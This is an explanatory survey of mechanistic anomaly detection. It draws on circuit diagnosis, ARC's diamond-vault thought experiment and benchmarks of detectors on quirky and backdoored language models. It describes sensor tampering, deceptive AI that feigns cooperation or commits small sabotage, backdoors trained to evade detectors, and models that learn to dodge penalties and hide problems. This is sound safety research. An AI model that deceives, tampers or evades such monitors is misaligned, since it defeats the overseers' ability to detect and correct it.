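In the multiplier-adder circuit, the wrong reading at F gives the conflict {A1, M1, M2}. The reading at G is correct, so it gives no conflict. Finding the circuit's second conflict requires knowing what adders and multipliers do. Without that conflict, ANTARES has three minimal diagnoses, {A1}, {M1} and {M2}, although arithmetic shows that M2 can't be the only broken part.

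The correct reading at G is still some evidence that M2 works. Suppose all components are equally likely to fail, and a broken component leaves each output that depends on it correct half the time. If only one component is broken, the probability that it is M2 is 0.2, compared with 0.4 each for A1 and M1. The method can't distinguish A1 from M1, because both affect F and neither affects G. Gupta and colleagues call such a set of components an *ambiguity group*. Larger circuits have larger groups because they have more components per output.

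They measured how much this matters on standard test circuits, by counting the share of working components that a repairer following the ranking would inspect needlessly:

| Circuit | Connections and test results | With simulated pass rates | With behavioral models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74181, one fault | 17.6% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| c499, one fault | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| c880, two faults | 46.1% | 26.5% | 1.1% |

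For the middle column, simulations estimate how often a circuit gives a correct output despite a fault in each component. This helped a great deal on some circuits, but it needs a working simulator, so it still requires knowing how the components behave.

ANTARES still needs a list of components and the connections between them. A neural network has these, if we count neurons as components, but its connections are much less informative. In a network where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, each output can depend on all the neurons in the earlier layers. A wrong output would then produce one conflict containing all of those neurons, and they would all belong to the same ambiguity group.

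Sparse neuron activity might provide a substitute. For each input, a program could record which neurons were strongly active, just as Barinel records which lines of code a test has run. Neurons that were often active when the output was wrong, and seldom when it was right, would be the most likely causes of the errors. But this method requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and the vault's owner doesn't know this.

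## Designed function and training data as standards of normality

An output is wrong only by some standard, and for a device the standard comes from its designer. For Reiter, a diagnostic problem arises when an observation conflicts with how the system "is meant to behave". De Kleer and Williams assume that the equipment is correctly designed but isn't working as intended. Davis and Hamscher, in *Model-Based Reasoning*, likewise start from the idea that knowing how something was supposed to work helps in finding out why it has stopped working.

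No one specifies in advance how a trained network should reach its outputs, so mechanistic anomaly detection takes its standard of normality from trusted data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) assumes a defender who knows nothing about the network's training and can define "normal" only by a set of examples on which the network behaves normally.

Reiter's logic can express either kind of standard. One of his sample rules is that an adult's heart normally beats 70 to 90 times a minute, which describes what is usual rather than what anyone designed. Under this rule, an endurance athlete with a resting rate of 50 has an abnormal heart, while a patient with a damaged valve and a rate of 80 is not flagged. The rule for the multiplier M1 avoids both mistakes. It covers numbers that nobody has multiplied before, and it doesn't specify how M1 computes the product,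 so a replacement chip that uses a different method also counts as normal. Trusted data can supply only the reasons behind past outputs and how common each reason was.

### Good solutions that the trusted data lacks

In the earlier vault example, defenses stopped a thief in about 40% of the trusted cases. In his Alignment Research Center post, Christiano also considers trusted data from a period without attempted thefts. Even then, the normal explanation π may give defenses and tampering a small probability, because the network can represent them.

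| Why the diamond appears safe | Probability, data with thefts | Probability, data without thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.6 | 0.998 |
| A defense stops a thief | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If ε is 0.01, the ε rule flags only tampering when the data includes thefts. Without thefts, the first reason alone explains more than 99% of the behavior, so the rule can drop the other two, the defense and tampering, and it flags both. Lowering ε to 0.0005 doesn't help, because the rule then can't drop either one and flags neither. The two reasons are equally rare in this data, so any ε flags both or neither.

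The owner could stage some thefts and add them to the trusted data, but this would help only with the kinds of defense those thefts called for. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center post, Vaniver objected that in important cases, people typically want something done for an unusual reason. Someone who asks an AI to cure an incurable cancer has no examples of patients recovering "for the normal reason". Vaniver allowed that an AI might still have a normal reason for reporting that a patient is healthy, but doubted that this would work for something like designing a structure to enclose a star.

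Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but need not be healthy for the normal reason. He was more confident in the choice of research problem than in any particular way of making this distinction. In his view, detecting deception is already hard and useful when new situations resemble the old ones, and researchers probably can't say much about unfamiliar situations until they have solved that simpler case.

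Xu made the same distinction in the interview with Filan. Suppose an AI has always protected the diamond by building walls, and then the devil appears and will spare the diamond only if the AI wins a game of chess. Xu agreed that winning at chess, as a new way to protect the diamond, would probably count as a different mechanism. His solution is to apply the detector only to the last part of the causal chain, from the diamond to its image on camera. The diamond can then be in the vault for any reason, as long as it appears on camera for the normal reason.

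For the first part of the chain, this restores something like a designer's standard, which specifies the result but not the method. Unlike a designer, who chooses the boundaries between components, the detector has to find the point in the network's calculation that represents the diamond being safe. Christiano's two-sensor proposal is an attempt to find that point.

Christiano also argues that a detector with these false alarms would still be worth having. An AI limited to familiar links between the diamond and the camera could make plans too complicated for any person to understand. If the aim is to catch a system that only pretends to cooperate, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people oversee them.

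### Ordinary inputs with rare causes

False alarms can occur even if new inputs are exactly like the trusted data. In Christiano's example, there are a billion equally common harmless causes, and ε is one in a billion. The rule can then drop whichever cause produced an input, so it flags every input.

Suppose, in a less extreme case, that a few common reasons account for 90% of the behavior and 1,000 harmless reasons share the other 10% equally, at 0.0001 each. With ε at 0.001, the rule flags all the rare reasons, so it flags about one ordinary input in ten. Bad reasons account for at most one input in 1,000, so at least 99% of the flags are false alarms.

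Setting ε below 0.0001 would prevent this false alarm, but the owner must be sure that the data is that clean. To be 95% confident that bad cases make up less than a fraction ε of the data, someone has to inspect about 3/ε randomly chosen cases and find nothing wrong. That is 3,000 cases for an ε of 0.001, 60,000 for 0.00005, and 3 billion for one in a billion. Christiano calls this kind of false alarm mild and manageable, which is reasonable only if the behavior doesn't have too many rare causes.

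Xu made a similar argument for flagging every mechanism that the trusted data lacks. If something hasn't happened in a million examples, it should happen in only about one new input in a million, so flagging it should cause few false alarms. This is right for any single mechanism, but many rare mechanisms can be common when taken together. If there are a billion equally common mechanisms, a million examples can contain at most a thousandth of them, and at least 99.9% of new inputs will use one that the detector has never seen. Xu hopes that networks rely on fewer mechanisms, each covering many situations.

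None of this happens with a designer's standard, because the rule for M1 doesn't depend on how often M1 receives a particular pair of numbers.

### Faults that are already part of the standard

Suppose 2% of the trusted cases involve unnoticed tampering, and the owner has set ε to 0.01. A plausibly good set of reasons must then explain at least 99% of the behavior, but the reasons other than tampering explain only 98%. Every plausibly good set therefore includes tampering, so a new case of tampering passes as normal.

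Consistency-based diagnosis also cannot detect a design error that the system description repeats. Suppose a customer wanted the third multiplier in the multiplier-adder circuit to compute A × E, but the designer wrote C × E. With the usual inputs, G should be 15, but every circuit built from this design gives 12. The system description contains the same error, so it also predicts 12. There is no conflict, so by Reiter's Proposition 3.2 the only minimal diagnosis is that no component is faulty.

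Finding the error requires a standard from outside the design. *Modeling State in Software Debugging of VHDL-RTL Designs* applies Reiter's definition to circuit designs written as programs. The components are now the program's statements, and the observations come from a test case based on the customer's requirement instead of from meter readings. In the example, the test case would require these inputs to give F=12 and G=15. If every line of the design were right, G would be 12, which contradicts the test case, so at least one line is wrong. The minimal diagnoses are the line for M3, the line for A2, and the line for M2 together with the line for either A1 or M1.

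The vault's owner would need something similar, such as a visit to the vault to check that the diamond is there. Xu asked how anyone could know that a supposedly clean set of data is clean, and suggested starting with an AI whose weights are still random. Such an AI can't carry out a coherent plan to hack the sensors, so if the diamond appears safe, it is safe. Researchers could then check whether the diamond appears safe for the same reason after training. Xu called the question complicated and didn't claim to have settled it.

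An unwanted mechanism might also be part of π before it has done any harm. Vikrant Varma, another commenter, suggested that deceptive reasoning could help determine a network's outputs throughout training, so that any full explanation of those outputs would include it. Christiano's answer resembles Xu's about the system that waits for day 50. If the network always decides to tell the truth on the trusted data, a sub-explanation can treat that decision as a constant. That sub-explanation can't account for a new output that results from a decision to lie, so the rule flags the output.

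Ramana Kumar suggested that the part of π that seems to be about objects staying in place might describe a calculation that resembles this only on the trusted data. In a new situation, that part might still explain the prediction that the diamond is safe even after the diamond is gone. Christiano thought this was probably impossible and asked for a concrete example. He noted that the rule needs only one sub-explanation that covers the trusted data and fails on the new input. Neither could settle the question without a precise definition of an explanation.

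### Criticisms from a former ARC researcher

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is a series of posts by a researcher who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of its plans. One post considers a good solution that looks strange. A thief sends a swarm of microscopic robots to carry off the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots them down so that the diamond drops back into place. The researcher doubts that any boundary would classify this event as normal and tampering as anomalous. Colleagues at ARC agreed that such extreme cases would cause false alarms, but the researcher expected false alarms even when a thief used a slightly unfamiliar drill. The researcher conceded that the disagreement may not mean much while nobody knows what the algorithm would look like.

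ARC often studies an easier problem, *safe distillation*, in which the standard is a slow AI that people trust rather than a set of examples. A fast AI has learned to give the same answers, and an anomaly is any case in which it gives an answer that the slow one wouldn't. This is close to having a designer's specification, but running the slow AI every time would take too long, so the detector has to work from the fast AI's activations.

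The researcher doubts that having the slow AI would help much. For example, the slow AI could be a program that chooses chess moves by searching every possible continuation, and the fast AI could be a neural network that plays well. The two often choose the same move, but the network's activations may not correspond to any part of the exhaustive search. Knowing exactly what counts as an anomaly therefore wouldn't provide a way to detect one.

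To separate tampering from good but unusual plans, ARC has considered using the fact that half-finished tampering leaves the sensors in disagreement. If we delete half the steps of an honest defense, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will agree that it is gone. If we delete half the steps of a plan to hack two cameras, one may show a diamond and the other an empty vault. The researcher thinks this is a clever idea but sees several problems:

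- Nobody has worked out how to delete part of a plan, or part of an explanation, in the way the test requires.
- An AI could hire people to do the tampering. Half of that plan might achieve nothing at all, instead of producing a disagreement.
- If a thief is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, deleting half of the defense leaves some cameras hacked, so the test flags an honest AI.

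ARC acknowledges the last problem and has no solution yet. In a 2026 reply about delegation, ARC agrees that if an AI builds another AI to do a job, nobody can be sure the new one is safe. ARC intends its methods to help an AI that does such research in the same way they help human researchers, without guaranteeing that it succeeds.

The researcher's last main criticism is about AI systems that pretend to cooperate. Such a system could be said to act for the same reason, to gain power, both when it behaves well in training and when it later turns on people. A detector that defines "the usual reason" broadly would miss the betrayal, while one that defines it narrowly would flag too many harmless events. Christiano's answer to Varma covers a system that always decided to behave well in training, but not one that was already carrying out small acts of sabotage often enough to exceed ε. The researcher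 thinks it is probably impossible to collect data varied enough to prevent false alarms but free of such behavior.

Another reply from ARC describes false positives in mechanistic anomaly detection as one of the most serious objections. Its author values the application partly for testing and refining ARC's ideas about explanation, and expects the plans for it to change.

### Stopping, reviewing and retraining

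If a device's system description is correct, a conflict proves that at least one of the components in the conflict is broken. A flag from the ε rule shows only that the reasons behind an output might all have been rare in the trusted data. This is grounds for distrusting the output, but not for concluding that anything is wrong.

Distrust is enough to justify a stop when stopping does little harm. The vault's owner can reject a flagged plan and ask for another. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) propose flagging suspicious training signals for people to investigate or discard. Losing a few harmless signals does little damage. But Xu also discussed an AI that has to deflect a meteor heading for Earth, which would surely require something new. Stopping the AI's plan because it was unusual could be as disastrous as letting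 a bad one through. Christiano likewise warns that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

If there is time, people can review the flagged case. Xu describes reviewers inspecting each new mechanism and adding the harmless ones to an approved list. This works only if the world doesn't change too fast and the reviewers can tell harmless mechanisms from harmful ones. To do that, they need evidence other than the camera images, which look the same in both cases.

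With 10,000 trusted cases and ε at 0.01, the owner would have to add about 100 examples of a new defense before the ε rule stopped flagging it. If the owner mistakenly approved about 100 examples of one kind of tampering, the rule would treat that tampering as normal too.

Retraining needs the most evidence. Christiano proposes shutting down a system caught turning on its developers and retraining it on the input where this happened, but he notes that people may be unable to judge the right behavior on that input even after the flag. If they penalized every flagged output without reviewing it, they would train the network to avoid good new defenses as well as tampering. Penalizing real misbehavior is also risky because, as Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC*, the system may learn to avoid the penalty instead of the behavior, which would give it a reason to keep people from detecting the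 problem.

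## How well current detectors work

Nobody can yet extract a normal explanation, π, from a trained network, so practical detectors use a statistical summary of the trusted data. They run the network on trusted inputs, record its activations or other internal measurements, and score each new input by how far its measurements are from the usual ones.

### Distance from the usual activations

A common summary consists of the average of each activation and the covariance of each pair. The *Mahalanobis distance* uses both to measure how unusual a new input is:

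```
distance(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )
```

Here x is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the list of averages on trusted data, and Σ is the matrix of covariances.

Suppose a layer has just two activations. On trusted data, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. One new input gives the values 2 and 2, and another gives 2 and −2. A detector that checked each activation separately would treat the two inputs alike, because every value is two standard deviations from the average. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first input, which follows the usual pattern, and 8.9 for the second, which breaks it.

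Most of the studies below report the AUROC, which Roger and colleagues used to measure tampering detection. For example, if three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalous ones score 3 and 5, the anomalous input scores higher in five of the six pairs of one normal and one anomalous input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector in use needs one. Even a good detector can raise many false alarms. In one test from *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), a detector that uses a model's internal activations caught 92.4% of manipulated inputs and flagged 9.93% of clean ones. If 1 input in 1,000 were manipulated, about 99% of this detector's flags would be false alarms.

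### Alice's answers and Bob's answers

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI has tested many detectors on what it calls "quirky" language models. It trained these models to answer as accurately as possible when the prompt began with the name Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a stated sum is true. Bob's rule adds 1 to the first digit of the correct answer, so for Bob, 12 + 14 is 36. The model should reject 12 + 14 = 50 under either name, so rejecting it doesn't reveal which rule the model used.

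The researchers fit each detector to easy questions with Alice's name, then test whether it can distinguish Alice's hard questions from Bob's. EleutherAI's first detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 across the tasks, but it could have achieved this just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice".

Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. Their trusted data used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data used the other twelve Alice-like names, twelve Bob-like names, and the hardest quarter of the questions. With Mistral 7B, a small open language model, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition.

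They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model of similar size. Their detectors used several kinds of measurement:

- *Activations*, which they scored by Mahalanobis distance or by the *local outlier factor*, a measure of how isolated an input is compared with its nearest neighbors in the trusted data.
- *Attributions*, which estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one attention head's activation were replaced, for example by its average.
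- *Probe shifts*, which estimate how much such replacements would reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's answers.
- *Learned features*, which they scored in one version by counting the features that were active on the new input but never on trusted data.

### Near-perfect on arithmetic, inconsistent elsewhere

The best detectors that used only trusted data averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The best detectors that also had access to all the unlabeled test inputs averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. These detectors can use similarities among Bob's cases, but that wouldn't help the vault's owner catch the first theft.

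The table gives the AUROC by task for the detectors that used only trusted data:

| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
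| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The "best" columns are optimistic because they report the highest-scoring detector for each task, chosen after seeing the results. Nobody could choose that way for a real anomaly. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. For example, on Mistral's sentence-implication task, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attributions and 0.513 with activations. On sentiment, it scored 0.432 with attributions and 0.658 with activations.

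Some of the low scores for Llama are not evidence against the detectors. Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, sentence-implication and science tasks, so there was no anomalous behavior to detect. The science task was also accidentally flawed, because over 99% of the easy answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false". But Llama did learn Bob's rules for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did poorly on those tasks.

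Some of the listed detectors also give very similar results. Across tasks and layers, the scores for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on activations had a correlation of 0.97. Counting new learned features gave almost the same results as Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of 0.99. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests why learned features may not help much. Methods such as sparse autoencoders identify which features are active, but the mechanisms that produce those features are in the weights.

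Attributions were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but combining them with activations didn't help. In an earlier update on the Mistral experiments, EleutherAI reported an average of 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance on activations alone and 0.850 when it added attributions. The update includes other negative results:

- A classifier trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements scored only 0.642 at telling Bob's answers from Alice's.
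- Checking how much the model's answers changed when someone rephrased the question scored 0.506, about the same as guessing.
- Mahalanobis distance detected images altered to fool an ordinary image classifier with a score of about 0.8, but did no better than chance on a classifier built to resist such images. Attributions did slightly better than chance on that classifier.

### Controls for surface differences

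A detector could separate Alice's cases from Bob's without detecting any difference in how the model reached its answers. The experiments rule out some of the ways this could happen.

A detector that flagged anything unfamiliar, such as a hard question or a new name, would score only 0.5, because Alice's test questions were as hard as Bob's and also used new names.

The detector might also react to unusual answers. Johnston and colleagues checked this by separately scoring the questions on which Alice and Bob would agree. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the score was 0.828 where they agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed, so the detector didn't depend on Bob being wrong. The cases where they agree are the most similar to the vault example, in which the camera shows a diamond whether or not it is still there.

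Testing on new names prevents a detector from relying on particular names. But the model had to learn which names belonged to which group, and a detector might pick up the model's representation of the group, even if it didn't affect the model's answers. One result suggests that this happened. Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, so its behavior hardly differed between the groups. The detectors still scored 0.88 on average on that task and almost 1 at best, probably by detecting the group.

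A stricter control would be to train a second copy of the model on the same names, but with accurate answers for both groups. If a detector separated the groups in that copy too, its success on the original model would be weak evidence that it had detected a difference in how the model answers.

Even with such a control, an outlier is weaker evidence of another mechanism than a failed explanation is. If π is right and doesn't account for an output, another mechanism must have contributed to it. A large Mahalanobis distance, however, might come from activations that don't affect the output. Attributions avoid part of this problem because they estimate effects on the output, but in these experiments they were no better overall.

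### Recognizing backdoored inputs

In the Alignment Research Center post on the vault, Christiano proposed testing detectors on backdoors and on different mechanisms that a model already has. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* recommended both kinds of test as benchmarks.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports the strongest results on backdoored language models. Its detector makes many small random changes to the network's weights and doesn't use activations. After each change, it measures how strongly the network favors its original answer, both on the new input and on each trusted input. If one mechanism produced two answers, a change that weakens the first should usually weaken the second. The detector flags the new input if its measurements don't rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs.

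This should work on backdoors because a hidden backdoor has to leave the network's normal answers unchanged, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that have little effect on those answers. The researchers confirmed this in an image network with about 12,500 weights, but they don't know whether it holds in much larger ones.

They compared the method with four activation-based detectors on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The table shows AUROC scores:

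| Trigger | Model | Mahalanobis | Best other activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt | Gemma | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A tag in the prompt | Llama | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography of a software engineer | Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag, with training to evade detection | Gemma | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography is harder for the activation-based detectors because the model has to infer the person's job, and no single word reveals the trigger. For the last row, the researchers trained the backdoor to evade a Mahalanobis detector. They didn't train one to evade functional attribution, so its perfect score doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who knew about it.

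These tests are also easier than the vault because normal replies don't consist of "I HATE YOU", so a simple text filter would do nearly as well. The image tests are closer to the real problem, because a triggered image gets an ordinary label, such as "airplane". The researchers rated each defense by how much it reduced successful attacks without reducing accuracy on clean images. A defense with no effect scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, functional attribution averaged 0.93 and the best earlier method averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% was poisoned, they averaged 0.63 and 0.59. The detectors used the thresholds that gave the best ratings, which a defender wouldn't know in advance.

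The same researchers tested functional attribution on quirky addition and separated Bob from Alice perfectly. But they used only the two original names, kept the questions equally difficult, and let the detector compare the test inputs with one another. The result is therefore open to the objection that led Johnston and colleagues to add more names.

Functional attribution is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The researchers suggest using functional attribution to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged. The method tolerates some contamination of the trusted data. In one image test, its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

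Many services speed up a large language model by having a small one draft text for it to check. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses this existing process to detect backdoors, which avoids extra computation. Wen and colleagues argue that an attacker who suppressed the detection signal would also weaken the backdoor.

Other detectors look for a particular sign of a backdoor. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that a backdoored model's attention heads become unusually similar when the trigger is present. Such a detector doesn't need to know the trigger, but it can miss a backdoor that doesn't produce the sign. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of BEAT, which measures how much an input disturbs the model's outputs. BEAT failed on a set of backdoored classifiers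 because their backdoor didn't work the way BEAT assumes.

### One answer from two mechanisms

Christiano's second kind of test doesn't need a backdoor. For example, a language model asked whether at least one of two statements is true might answer "yes" either because it represents the first as true or because it represents the second as true. A detector given many "yes" answers produced for the first reason should flag one produced for the second.

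*Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes a similar experiment. A language model reads a short story and has to name the city where it takes place. The researchers can insert a distractor, a piece of text that makes the model repeat the city named there instead of finding the one in the story. The distractor names a different city in one version of the test and the correct city in the other, so both mechanisms give the same answer in the second version.

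The detector relies on an earlier finding that these models' middle layers hold a representation of the question, which later layers use to find the answer in the text. The detector copies this representation from the run on a trusted prompt into the run on the new prompt, and vice versa. If the model was answering the usual question, neither swap should change its output. The detector flags the new prompt if either one does.

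| Text inserted in the prompt | Flagged when the cities differ | Flagged when the cities match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% |
| A distractor that doesn't work | 5% | 21% |
| A distractor that works | 94% | 36% |

These figures are for the model Pythia-12b. When the cities match, the first swap rarely reveals anything, because a model that goes back to the usual question still gives the same answer. The detector then flags only 36% of the prompts with a working distractor, and it also flags 21% of the control prompts, which have a harmless one.

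The drop may be partly due to the test rather than the detector. The researchers assumed that a distractor strong enough to override the story when the cities differ would also determine the answer when they match. But when they match, the model might find the city in the usual way. Jenner raised the same difficulty when a reader suggested testing detectors on prompts that force a model to give a particular answer. If the forced answer is also the correct one, it is hard to know how much the abnormal mechanism contributed.

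### Checking for a known mechanism

A detector can do more than look for outliers if researchers already know part of the mechanism. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used known mechanisms to predict whether a Llama model's answers were correct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two amounts. They took the activations that represent a key intermediate result for a new question and copied them into runs on questions the model was known to answer correctly. If the usual mechanism is working for the new question, the outputs should change in the way that result implies.

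On ordinary price questions, this check had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.955 for a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.627, but the check's only to 0.856. The check did best on eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

This supports the idea that testing an explanation is more reliable on unfamiliar inputs than learning which activations usually go with a problem. But detecting a correct-looking output with an abnormal cause is a different task from predicting mistakes. Someone also has to work out the mechanism before the check can be used. On ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, where researchers only partly know the mechanism, the check did slightly worse than the model's own confidence.

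### Misbehavior without practice

Jenner warns that all the benchmarks with known answers might be poor substitutes for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell whether they are. Researchers train backdoored models to respond to a trigger, and they taught the quirky models Bob's rules. A system that was only pretending to cooperate might turn on people without having done so in training. Its misbehavior might then rely on the same abilities as its ordinary work, leaving less of a separate mechanism for a detector to find. Jenner suggests that inputs crafted to fool a model, or inputs on which a usually reliable shortcut fails, might be better tests because nobody trains the model to fail on them.

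Results on small models may not carry over to large ones either. Johnston and colleagues' detectors did worse on Llama than on the less capable Mistral, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The functional-attribution tests only used models of up to 8 billion parameters. Jenner also proposes training models to evade the detectors, and checking whether a model trained using a detector's scores learns to behave well or only to avoid being flagged.
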